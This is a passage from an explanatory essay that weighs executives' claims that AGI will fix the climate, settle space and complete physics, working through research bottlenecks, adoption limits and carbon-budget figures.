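# Will AGI fix the climate, settle space and complete physics? The claims and how to judge them

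## What exactly has been claimed, and by whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies trying to build one, have long described it as a means to other ends, especially scientific discovery. Since 2024, leaders of such companies have said that AI will fix the climate, discover all of physics and let people settle space.

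Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, mentioned fixing the climate, settling space and completing physics in one sentence of a September 2024 essay. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, has talked about new energy sources and colonising the galaxy. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI and the rocket maker SpaceX, has predicted that xAI's chatbot will discover new physics. Headlines and short quotations have since left out some of the hedges, so it helps to read the exact words.

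### AGI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is a stronger term than AGI and means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The news site OODA Loop made a similar distinction in its report on Altman's essay. AGI would match human intelligence at many tasks without specific training for each, and superintelligence would surpass AGI.

In practice, people blur the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news site, describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", while Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, called it algorithms "just as smart as humans". The technology writer Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, joked that superintelligence was the new name for AGI.

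The companies' definitions of AGI differ in kind as well as in degree. A 2025 TIME piece on Hassabis compares OpenAI's definition with his. OpenAI means a technology that outperforms humans at most economically valuable tasks. Hassabis wants a system that comes up with new explanations of the universe. His test would be to give it only the information Einstein had and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A system that proposed an important new hypothesis in mathematics, instead of only settling an old one, would also impress him.

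The meaning of a prediction about AGI depends on how AGI is defined. On Hassabis's definition, the claim that AGI will discover new physics is close to a tautology, because a system that could not make such discoveries would not count as AGI. The only uncertainty is whether and when AGI will arrive. On OpenAI's definition, the claim could easily be false, since a system might qualify by outperforming people at accounting, coding and contract law without ever adding anything to physics. Neither definition requires AGI to stabilize the climate or build a town on Mars, so the claim that it will do either always needs a separate argument.

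Other speakers avoid the term "AGI". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote instead of "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Altman has called AGI "not a super useful term", according to a CNBC report that Lockwood cites in a collection of dated AI predictions. He may well be right, but without the term it is harder for others to hold him to his claims.

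### Altman, from 2024 to 2026

In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay he posted on his website on 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) predicted that triumphs such as "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics" would "eventually become commonplace", though he added that this "will happen incrementally". He expected "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" to make them possible.

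Altman's essay gives no date for the three triumphs. It contains two time spans, but he attached them to other claims. He wrote that within "the next couple of decades" people will do things that would have looked like magic to their grandparents. He also wrote that it is "possible" that superintelligence will exist "in a few thousand days", adding that it may take longer but that he was confident of getting there. It would therefore be wrong to report that he promised a repaired climate within a few thousand days.

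Even the date for superintelligence is very loose. Siegler pointed out that "a few thousand" has to mean at least 3,000 days, which runs to December 2032, and that anything short of 10,000 days, or early 2052, would still fit the phrase. Because the prediction also says "it may take longer", no date would prove it wrong. The sentence containing "commonplace" cannot be quite literal, since people can discover all of physics only once. It probably makes more sense as a loose indication of how large the coming changes will be than as three specific predictions.

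Altman also made his predictions conditional on building enough infrastructure. Without it, he wrote, AI would be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. Siegler read the essay as a plea to governments for chips and power. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* reported that OpenAI was close to raising about $6 billion at the time, and called Altman's answers to his critics "long on enthusiasm but short on specifics". That criticism seems fair for the three triumphs, because he named two ingredients, intelligence and energy, but didn't describe any steps.

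A second essay, from June 2025, gives more dates. According to a summary on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), the essay predicted that systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, that robots that do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027, and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Intelligence and energy are the two ingredients in the 2024 essay, so together the essays put the preconditions for the three triumphs in the 2030s.

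By the summer of 2026 Altman's language about AI itself had grown stronger. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast, in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported on 27 July. Fortune describes the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses humans. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had given a date several years later. Either the event came early or Altman was using the word more loosely than Fortune does. Loose usage is the better guess, given the casual "like".

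Another remark by Altman circulated around the same time. NDTV Profit reported that he said on a podcast, "We are close to creating a genie that can grant any wish," and added that people would still have to decide what to wish for. NDTV Profit's account doesn't mention the climate, space or physics. Taken literally, the remark covers anything anyone might want, including all three, so it is useless as a forecast of any of them.

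On 1 December 2026, at Amazon Web Services' re:Invent conference in Las Vegas, Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would help people "discover new science". This wording comes from ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), a Press Trust of India report. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) quotes him as saying "discovering science", without "new", and this discrepancy makes the forecast harder to check. The dates in the talk apply to people's expectations of what AI will do, which he said will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, and that could happen without any change in the climate.

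### Hassabis and Musk

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 on a two-step plan: "Solve intelligence", then "Use it to solve everything else". McDowell (2026) heard him recall it at Stanford's business school. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Fortune). He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In the post announcing the change, he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" (quoted by AFP in *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, ETV Bharat, 2026).

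His most striking statement about space comes from an interview with WIRED, which Burleigh reported in June 2025. He said AGI can solve "root-node problems", meaning problems on which many others depend, and his examples were terrible diseases, longer and healthier lives, and new energy sources. "If everything goes well", he said, an era of "radical abundance" should follow. "If that all happens", it should be an era "where we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". He added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030."

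According to Fortune's headline, Hassabis predicted that we will colonise the galaxy "in 2030". The headline omits both of his ifs and the word "begin". It is also unclear whether "that" in his statement refers to the voyages or to the whole era of flourishing, though the second reading is more charitable. Hassabis told WIRED that AGI might come in five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. By his own estimates, colonisation could therefore be due to start up to five years before the technology that is supposed to drive it.

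By February 2026 he was giving a longer timeline and using a milder verb. He told Fortune that "in 10, 15 years' time", or between 2036 and 2041, the world would be in a "new golden era of discovery". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reports that he also predicted new materials that would solve the energy crisis through fusion or solar breakthroughs and eventually let humanity "explore the galaxy". Lichtenberg's closing line extends the timeline to reaching the stars, though the ten to fifteen years originally referred only to the era of discovery.

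Hassabis's claim about physics is more an ambition than a forecast. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes his ultimate goal as using AI to solve problems in science and "understand the deepest mysteries of the universe".

Musk's claim is the narrowest and the easiest to check. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI's chatbot, in July 2025, he said that Grok "might discover new physics next year, and within two years, I'd say almost certainly". Israel Hayom (2025) gives the fullest quotation. Scientific American reported only that new physics was possible by the end of 2026, and BGR's *Musk Unveils 'PhD-Level' Grok 4 AI Following Nazi Chatbot Uproar* also leaves out the two-year prediction. Because Musk said only that Grok "might" discover new physics in 2026, a year without any would not prove him wrong. His two-year prediction could be proved wrong in July 2027,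 provided that people agree on what counts as new physics, which he did not spell out. He was firmer still about useful new technologies, which he expected from Grok by the end of 2026 and said he would be "shocked" not to see.

A speaker who makes a forecast claims that something will happen. One who makes a conditional claim says it will happen if something else happens first, and one who expresses a hope doesn't claim that it will happen at all. Sorting the statements takes some judgement because a speaker can switch between these kinds mid-sentence.

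| Speaker | Date | Goal | Deadline | Condition | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 23 September 2024 | Fix the climate, found a space colony, discover all of physics | None ("eventually") | Nearly limitless intelligence, abundant energy | Forecast without a date |
| Altman | 23 September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", perhaps longer | Enough computing power and energy | Forecast, heavily hedged |
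| Altman | June 2025 | Systems with novel insights; abundant intelligence and energy | 2026 ("likely"); the 2030s | None given | Forecast |
| Altman | July 2026 | A "genie" that grants any wish | "Close" | People choose the wishes | Hope in the form of a forecast |
| Altman | 1 December 2026 | Help in discovering new science | OpenAI's next class of models | None given | Forecast |
| Hassabis | June 2025 | New energy sources; travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy | Space: to "begin" in 2030 | AGI, and "if everything goes well" | Conditional |
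| Hassabis | February 2026 | A golden era of discovery; fusion or solar breakthroughs; explore the galaxy | 10 to 15 years for the era; none for the galaxy | None given | Forecast for the era, hope for the galaxy |
| Musk | July 2025 | Grok discovers new physics | 2026 ("might"); July 2027 ("almost certainly") | None given | Forecast |

### Weak and strong readings

Each of the three goals has a weak reading that could come true without most people noticing, and a strong one that would be among the largest events in history. The speakers rarely say which they mean, and a deadline is of little use without that information.

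For the climate, the weak reading is that AI helps to cut emissions, for instance by finding better battery materials or running power grids with less waste. The strong reading is that AI brings net greenhouse gas emissions to zero and warming stops. Altman's word "fixing" suggests the strong reading, but his "incrementally" suggests the weak one. Hassabis talks about energy, which is a large part of the problem but not all of it.

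A forecast may refer to capability, deployment or transformation. Capability means that a system can do something, deployment means that the thing is in wide use, and transformation means that society has changed because of it. An AI system that designs a much better solar cell has shown a capability. The cell reduces emissions when people manufacture it, install it by the million and switch off the coal plants. Everything that Hassabis described about fusion and solar power could happen in laboratories without much effect on the climate.

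For space, the weak reading is a crewed outpost that depends on supplies from Earth, as the International Space Station does. The strong reading is a self-sustaining settlement that would survive if those supplies stopped. Altman's "space colony" could mean either. Hassabis's "colonize the galaxy" goes far beyond both because it requires settlements around other stars. But he weakened it with "begin to happen", and a generous judge might count a successful test of a new rocket engine as a beginning. His 2026 phrase, "explore the galaxy", is weaker still, since astronomers have been doing that with telescopes for centuries.

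For physics, the weak reading is that AI will produce new results. Musk's claim fits this reading imperfectly, because "new physics" can mean something stronger. Particle physicists usually reserve the phrase for phenomena outside the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. In everyday speech, it can mean any new finding about the physical world. A Grok-assisted calculation of some property of a known material would qualify in the everyday sense but not the specialist one.

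The strong reading is a theory of everything, a single consistent theory of all fundamental forces and particles, including gravity. Altman's "all of physics" may mean more than that. A theory of everything would supply the basic laws, but people or machines would still have to work out what those laws imply for turbulent water or a superconductor, which is the kind of work most physicists do. Hassabis's test for AGI falls somewhere in the middle. A system that reached general relativity from what Einstein knew would have done far more than add a result, but it would have produced a theory of gravity alone, and the problem of joining gravity to quantum mechanics would remain unsolved.

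## Why would more intelligence bring these results, and what could hold it back?

Altman's essay skipped the steps that lead from abundant intelligence and energy to a stable climate or a space colony. Other people have written those steps out. Their versions differ in detail but share four premises:

1. AGI arrives.
2. Its owners can copy it and run it fast, so the world gains far more research labour than human scientists supply today.
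3. A shortage of research and design is the main thing that holds the goals back.
4. People can build and adopt the results quickly.

If all four premises hold, the goals should follow fairly soon after AGI. But the argument needs every premise, so someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about 41%. Some goals also depend more on a given premise than others do. Fixing the climate depends heavily on quick adoption, because new equipment has to be installed in millions of homes, while completing physics hardly depends on it.

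Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Some doubt that AGI is near. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks people's arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, includes the view that general intelligence may require major breakthroughs beyond deep learning, the technique behind current systems. One speaker in the study doubts that AI could rapidly improve itself, arguing that intelligence comes from brain, body and surroundings working together, and that improving one part of such a system creates new bottlenecks in the others. This objection applies to explosive growth in AI research labour but not to ordinary copying, because a company with one working system can run a million copies of it if it has enough chips.

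Economists who study growth tend to question whether research is the main constraint. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly reject the last premise, that people will adopt the results quickly.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from people forecasting different things, such as a technical capability or a change in society. They also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. So better definitions would help, but they wouldn't settle whether the premises are true.

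### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, makes the optimistic case for AI and lists what could slow progress. It is mainly about health, poverty, government and work, and doesn't forecast any of Altman's three triumphs. Amodei complains that talk of space exploration gives discussions of AI a "sci-fi" tone that makes people take them less seriously. His reasoning about limits still applies to all three goals.

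The owners of Amodei's "powerful AI" could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. It would have no body, but it could direct laboratory equipment, robots and people through a computer. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and kept the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on AI's dangers.

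Amodei thinks the effect of such a system will fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little. To estimate it, he borrowed the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning the benefit of adding one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposed to assess the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

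He guessed at five factors that limit what more intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow and researchers often have to finish one experiment before designing the next. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. People impose constraints through laws, habits and clinical trials. He says regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the effect of nuclear power, supersonic flight and other inventions that worked technically. The last factor is the laws of physics, which nothing can get around.

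All of these limits except the laws of physics may loosen with time. An AI system could help build the larger accelerator that produces the missing data, or develop a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals. Amodei therefore expects AI to face severe bottlenecks at first and to find more and more ways around them later.

His best-known estimate is about biology. He guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. That period begins when powerful AI exists, so the estimate doesn't give a calendar date by itself. The major discoveries he means are tools such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks that roughly one arrives each year and that together they arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology.

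He offers three reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for general gene editing. Finally, successful projects were often small ones that few people had thought promising.

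This is decent evidence that biology is short of ideas, though his sample is biased. A list of famous discoveries includes only cases where somebody had the right idea and it worked, so it leaves out problems that have stalled for lack of a good experiment. The same few people may also succeed repeatedly because early success brought them better laboratories.

Amodei thinks a tenfold speed-up is possible despite clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. He adds that medicine has an unusually good record of putting its inventions to use. His estimate is therefore harder to apply to energy or space, where a working invention may go unused for much longer.

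### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing shows how much a slow step matters. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl considered what happens when only part of a program can run faster. His reasoning leads to what people now call Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

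Suppose a research project takes ten years, eight of thinking and two of experiments, and AI does the thinking 100 times faster. The eight years shrink to about a month, but the experiments still take two years, so the project takes 2.08 years and runs 4.8 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take two years, so it can never run more than 5 times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if AI thinks 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI thinks 100 times faster | Ceiling |
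|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

For most projects in the table, the share of time spent thinking matters more than the quality of the AI. The formula also shows that, however clever the AI is, a single project can run ten times faster only if thinking takes up at least 90% of the time, or if AI speeds up the waiting, building and testing as well. Anyone who predicts a tenfold speed-up in some field is in effect predicting one or the other.

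*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, compares chess with driving. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of training, because it could learn everything by playing against itself. After about 20 years of development, Waymo's self-driving cars still didn't offer rides on freeways or in snow when the essay appeared. Waymo's engineers had to test each stage on real roads. In Amdahl's terms, *p* was close to 100% for chess and far lower for driving.

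The law applies only to a single project whose steps come one after another, whereas a million AI researchers can run many projects side by side. Working in parallel produces more results per year but doesn't shorten the wait for any result that depends on a long chain of experiments. Amodei uses this distinction when he says he is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years' worth in a single year.

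### Essential tasks and scarcer ideas

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the same problem for a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and machines take over more and more of them. If doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing too little of another, growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve, no matter how good machines become at everything else.

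How tightly this binds depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a plentiful input can stand in for a scarce one. A standard formula shows the effect. Let *T* be the amount of thinking that goes into research and *W* the amount of physical work, with both equal to 1 today, and give thinking a weight of 80%:

output = (0.8 × T^ρ + 0.2 × W^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ)

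When the elasticity is one half, this becomes Amdahl's formula, and 100 times more thinking gives 4.8 times more output. When the elasticity is one, it gives about 40 times more output, and there is no ceiling. When it is zero, extra thinking adds nothing. Nobody can yet measure the elasticity for machines that do most of the thinking in science, so two forecasters who agree about AI could still differ by a factor of eight on what it would achieve.

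Bottlenecks can also spread from one industry to another. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the difficulty of predicting technological change, draws on work by Acemoglu and colleagues to explain that an industry that innovates slowly holds back every industry that needs its inventions, and these then hold back others. The paper connects this with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort yields less than it used to across many sectors. In their best-known example, keeping computer chip density doubling at its regular pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

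According to *Making AI Inevitable*, rising research costs make it harder to produce the inventions that would break the bottlenecks. That is plausible, but rising research costs and bottlenecks call for different remedies. If ideas are getting harder to find, more researchers can make up for it, and AGI might supply enormous numbers of them. More researchers would help much less with a bottleneck such as the wait for a pilot plant to open.

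### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what such a supply of researchers would do, and argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

They start from the growth of human research effort, about 4% a year. In March 2025, they estimated that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run such systems was growing about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year. While AI does little research, this growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI matches human research effort, which they think likely within two decades, the total starts to grow at close to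 the AI rate.

A century of progress in a decade would take ten times the research effort if progress rose in proportion to effort, but the model includes two kinds of diminishing returns. One is "fishing out", where researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. The other is "stepping on toes", where people working on the same thing at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With both included, research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year.

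In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. In their model, this would bring more than 300 years of progress. Returns diminish very steeply, since around 17,000 times the effort of the 600-fold case brings only about three times the progress. But on their assumptions, AI supplies so much effort that the target is still easy to reach.

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this model treats research as pure thought, and that experiments, equipment and physical labour would slow it down. They therefore raise the required growth in AI research effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their projections still exceed this by a wide margin, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

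The allowance is the weakest part of the calculation. It assumes that AI can overcome a physical limit with more thinking. That is reasonable if thinking can easily replace physical work, and a factor of ten might even be too much. But under Amdahl's law, if more than a tenth of the work is physical and can't go any faster, a tenfold speed-up is impossible, whether the effort increases 10,000 times or ten billion times.

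They also reply that overall progress is an average. Even with no advance in medicine or high-energy physics, they write, enough progress in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could still add up to a century's worth. That is enough for their argument that society would face many upheavals at once, but it does much less to support Altman's three triumphs. A stable climate or a town on Mars requires progress in particular fields, and a century of progress in mathematics within a decade wouldn't make up for a lack of power lines. They also expect the smallest gains where experiments are slow or expensive.

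### Can better thinking shrink the slow part?

The bottleneck argument depends on *p* staying the same, and there are good reasons to think it wouldn't. A smarter researcher needs fewer experiments. Suppose better theory makes half of the experiments in the ten-year project above unnecessary. The total time drops from 2.08 years to 1.08, which is 9.3 times faster than the original ten years. Making the AI think 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would have raised the speed-up only from 4.8 to just under 5.

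MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to do this. AI systems doing research could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour choosing the most informative experiments to run. Their main example of specialised AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and they estimate that matching this with experimental methods would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years.

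AlphaFold is a fair example of thinking replacing laboratory work, but it learned from a large public collection of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. Where no such collection exists, someone has to make the measurements before a similar system can replace them. It is harder to say how far theory alone could go in fundamental physics, where the missing data may require machines that nobody has built.

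The AI that Amodei has in mind for biology would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, telling people or robots how to run them, and inventing new ways to measure things. He thinks the many biologists who expect AI to analyse their data better, but not to produce more or better data, picture it too narrowly. If he is right, some of the work that seems to have a fixed, physical pace is slow because good methods are lacking. But he also thinks researchers must repeat some experiments a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce, so the slow part would shrink without disappearing.

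### Robots that build robots

The physical work could also go faster. In the same ten-year project, if robots carry out the two years of experiments three times faster and AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes about nine months, or 13 times faster overall.

A much bolder version of this idea is the "industrial explosion", which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe in detail for Forethought. MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise the logic. Machines have always needed people to work with them, so a factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs out of workers. If AI and skilful robots could replace nearly all human labour, that limit would disappear. Robots could mine the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots and build the next factory. Industry would then grow the way a population does, with each generation producing a larger one.

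Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, divides the transformation into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without human help, and finally manufacturing places individual atoms. The two also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would set.

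Those limits would have to end weekly doubling quickly, since an economy that doubled every week for a year would grow more than four quadrillion times larger. That may not be a serious objection to the claims about the climate or a settlement in space, because either would require far fewer than a few dozen doublings. It is harder to explain how the first doublings would happen.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see two main barriers for robots, control and cost. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots outside specialised tasks to that of an extremely drunk person, but thought it was improving rapidly. On cost, they point to solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while total installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is a fall of roughly a quarter for each doubling of capacity. Robots could follow a similar path, but solar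 panels took almost fifty years. We can use this pattern to estimate how much cheaper robots might become as production doubles, but not how long each doubling would take.

The argument fills a gap in the optimistic case, since factories that build factories would be one way to turn abundant intelligence into abundant energy. But it has less evidence behind it than any other part of that case, because no country has yet had an industry that expands without human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect a gradual start, with people building the first capable robots.

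### Slow adoption

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their argument, first published earlier that year, that a long chain of causes connects a new AI capability to a change in society, and that people benefit only when they put AI to use. In their view, many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example of slow institutions is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

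*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a talk at the World Bank, divides the path from a new method to changes in how people work into four stages, with an example of each. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. A company turns it into a product, such as an editor that helps people write code. Individuals then try it out, for instance by making simple apps. Last, people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. When factories switched to electricity, the full benefits took decades, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

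Prospect, a British magazine, sums up their forecast as "decades, not months" for AI to transform most fields. One reason it gives is that hospital AI systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in practice. Another is that self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads.

Their evidence on adoption depends on the difference between having access to AI and really using it. Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

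These numbers show that a tool can have many users but be used very little. But they all date from 2025 or earlier and describe tools much weaker than AGI. A doctor who ignores an unreliable chatbot might use a system that was nearly always right. The argument is stronger on obstacles that have little to do with the quality of the technology, such as permits, liability, local opposition to new power plants and the need for many organisations to change at once.

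*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an internet forum, objects that slow effects don't make a technology normal, because a slow transformation could still differ in kind from anything before it. The point about the word "normal" is reasonable, though Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects. For the three goals, speed is the main issue. If adoption takes decades, Altman's forecast that these triumphs will "eventually" become commonplace could still come true, but Hassabis's remark that the colonisation of the galaxy would begin in 2030 would be much less plausible.

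Some optimists accept much of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to keep limiting important decisions, even with superintelligent advisers. Amodei hopes AI could also help improve institutions, for example by making clinical trials more efficient. That is possible, but governments and voters would have to agree to the improvements, and they can refuse good advice.

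Narayanan and Kapoor's view is difficult to test against new AI models, as they acknowledge. Their argument doesn't assume that progress in AI will stall, so they think neither a disappointing release nor an impressive one should change how many people support it. Evidence about how much people use AI, and what they change in order to use it, would be a better test. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This is a little surprising, because self-improvement should make little difference to the important limits if they really lie outside the technology. The concession leaves some room for Amodei's idea that a sufficiently capable system would find ways around limits that look fixed today.

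## Could AI solve climate change?

Altman wrote of "fixing the climate" without explaining what would count as fixed. People use "fix" and "solve" for at least three goals: net-zero emissions, a stable temperature, and a planet cooled by reflecting sunlight. AI could help with each, but much more with some than with others.

### What "solve" could mean

At net zero, people remove as much carbon dioxide (CO2) from the air each year as they add. Climate scientists expect warming from CO2 to stop soon after that point, so the temperature would roughly stabilise if methane and other greenhouse gases fell too. It wouldn't drop back unless people also removed CO2 that earlier generations emitted.

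Reflecting sunlight could cool the planet without removing any CO2. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, threw enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Aircraft could spread reflective particles there deliberately, and fairly cheaply. But CO2 would keep building up and making the oceans more acidic, and crews would have to keep replacing the particles as they fell out of the air. If they stopped, the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly. An AI system could perhaps design better particles or predict which regions would lose rain, but it couldn't settle who gets to choose the world's temperature, which is probably the harder problem.

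Most claims about AI and the climate are about emissions. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group that estimates the world's CO2 emissions every year, projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels in 2026, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Deforestation and other land-use changes bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Fossil emissions should fall by 0.4%. But Pierre Friedlingstein, who coordinates the project's report, attributes about half of that fall to the war in Iran and the crisis in the Middle East, and doesn't rule out a rebound in 2027, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026).

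The remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, it is 150 billion tonnes, which is less than four years of emissions at the 2026 rate. It is 510 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C, or about 12 and 24 years of emissions. The budgets for 1.5°C and 2°C differ by 885 billion tonnes, so every 100 billion tonnes emitted adds roughly 0.06°C. At current emissions, the world would warm by about 0.24°C per decade. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* gives a similar figure, 0.27°C, for human-caused warming over the past ten years.

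According to United Nations researchers cited in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), a German news agency report, greenhouse gas emissions would have to be 45% below their 2025 level by 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Governments' current plans would cut them by 15% at most. Emissions are close to 58 billion tonnes a year in CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The shortfall in 2035 is therefore about 17 billion tonnes a year.

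### How much AI could save

In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published *Energy and AI*. The report estimates what would happen if people widely adopted AI applications that already exist. The examples in its chapter *AI and climate change* are mostly modest improvements. Better control of heating and air conditioning can save around 10% of a building's energy, better routes and driving can save vehicles 5 to 10%, and a better fuel mix can make cement production over 2% more efficient.

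Together, such improvements would cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about as much as the world now emits from fossil fuels in 13 days. The IEA concluded that the savings could be much larger than the emissions from data centres but "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change" (quoted in Axios, *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"*, 2025).

This estimate could be too low or too high. The IEA left out any breakthroughs that AI might bring, so we can learn little about AGI from the number. But it also warned that nothing currently ensures wide adoption, and that the effect could be marginal without it. Driverless cars could raise emissions if people use them instead of public transport.

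*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger figure of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035. Its lead author, Nicholas Stern, is an economist known for his work on the costs of climate change. The paper covers three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's emissions: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars and other light vehicles.

New products tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Stern and colleagues drew such curves from the history of similar technologies. They rated each clean product on a five-step scale for how affordable, attractive and accessible it is, and weighted the ratings based partly on expert opinion. They used the combined score to estimate the product's market share in 2035, once without AI and once with the ratings they thought AI could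 achieve. If AI finds proteins that make meat substitutes taste better, for example, their attractiveness rating rises, and so does their estimated market share. For electricity and vehicles, they also estimated how much more efficiently AI could run the equipment.

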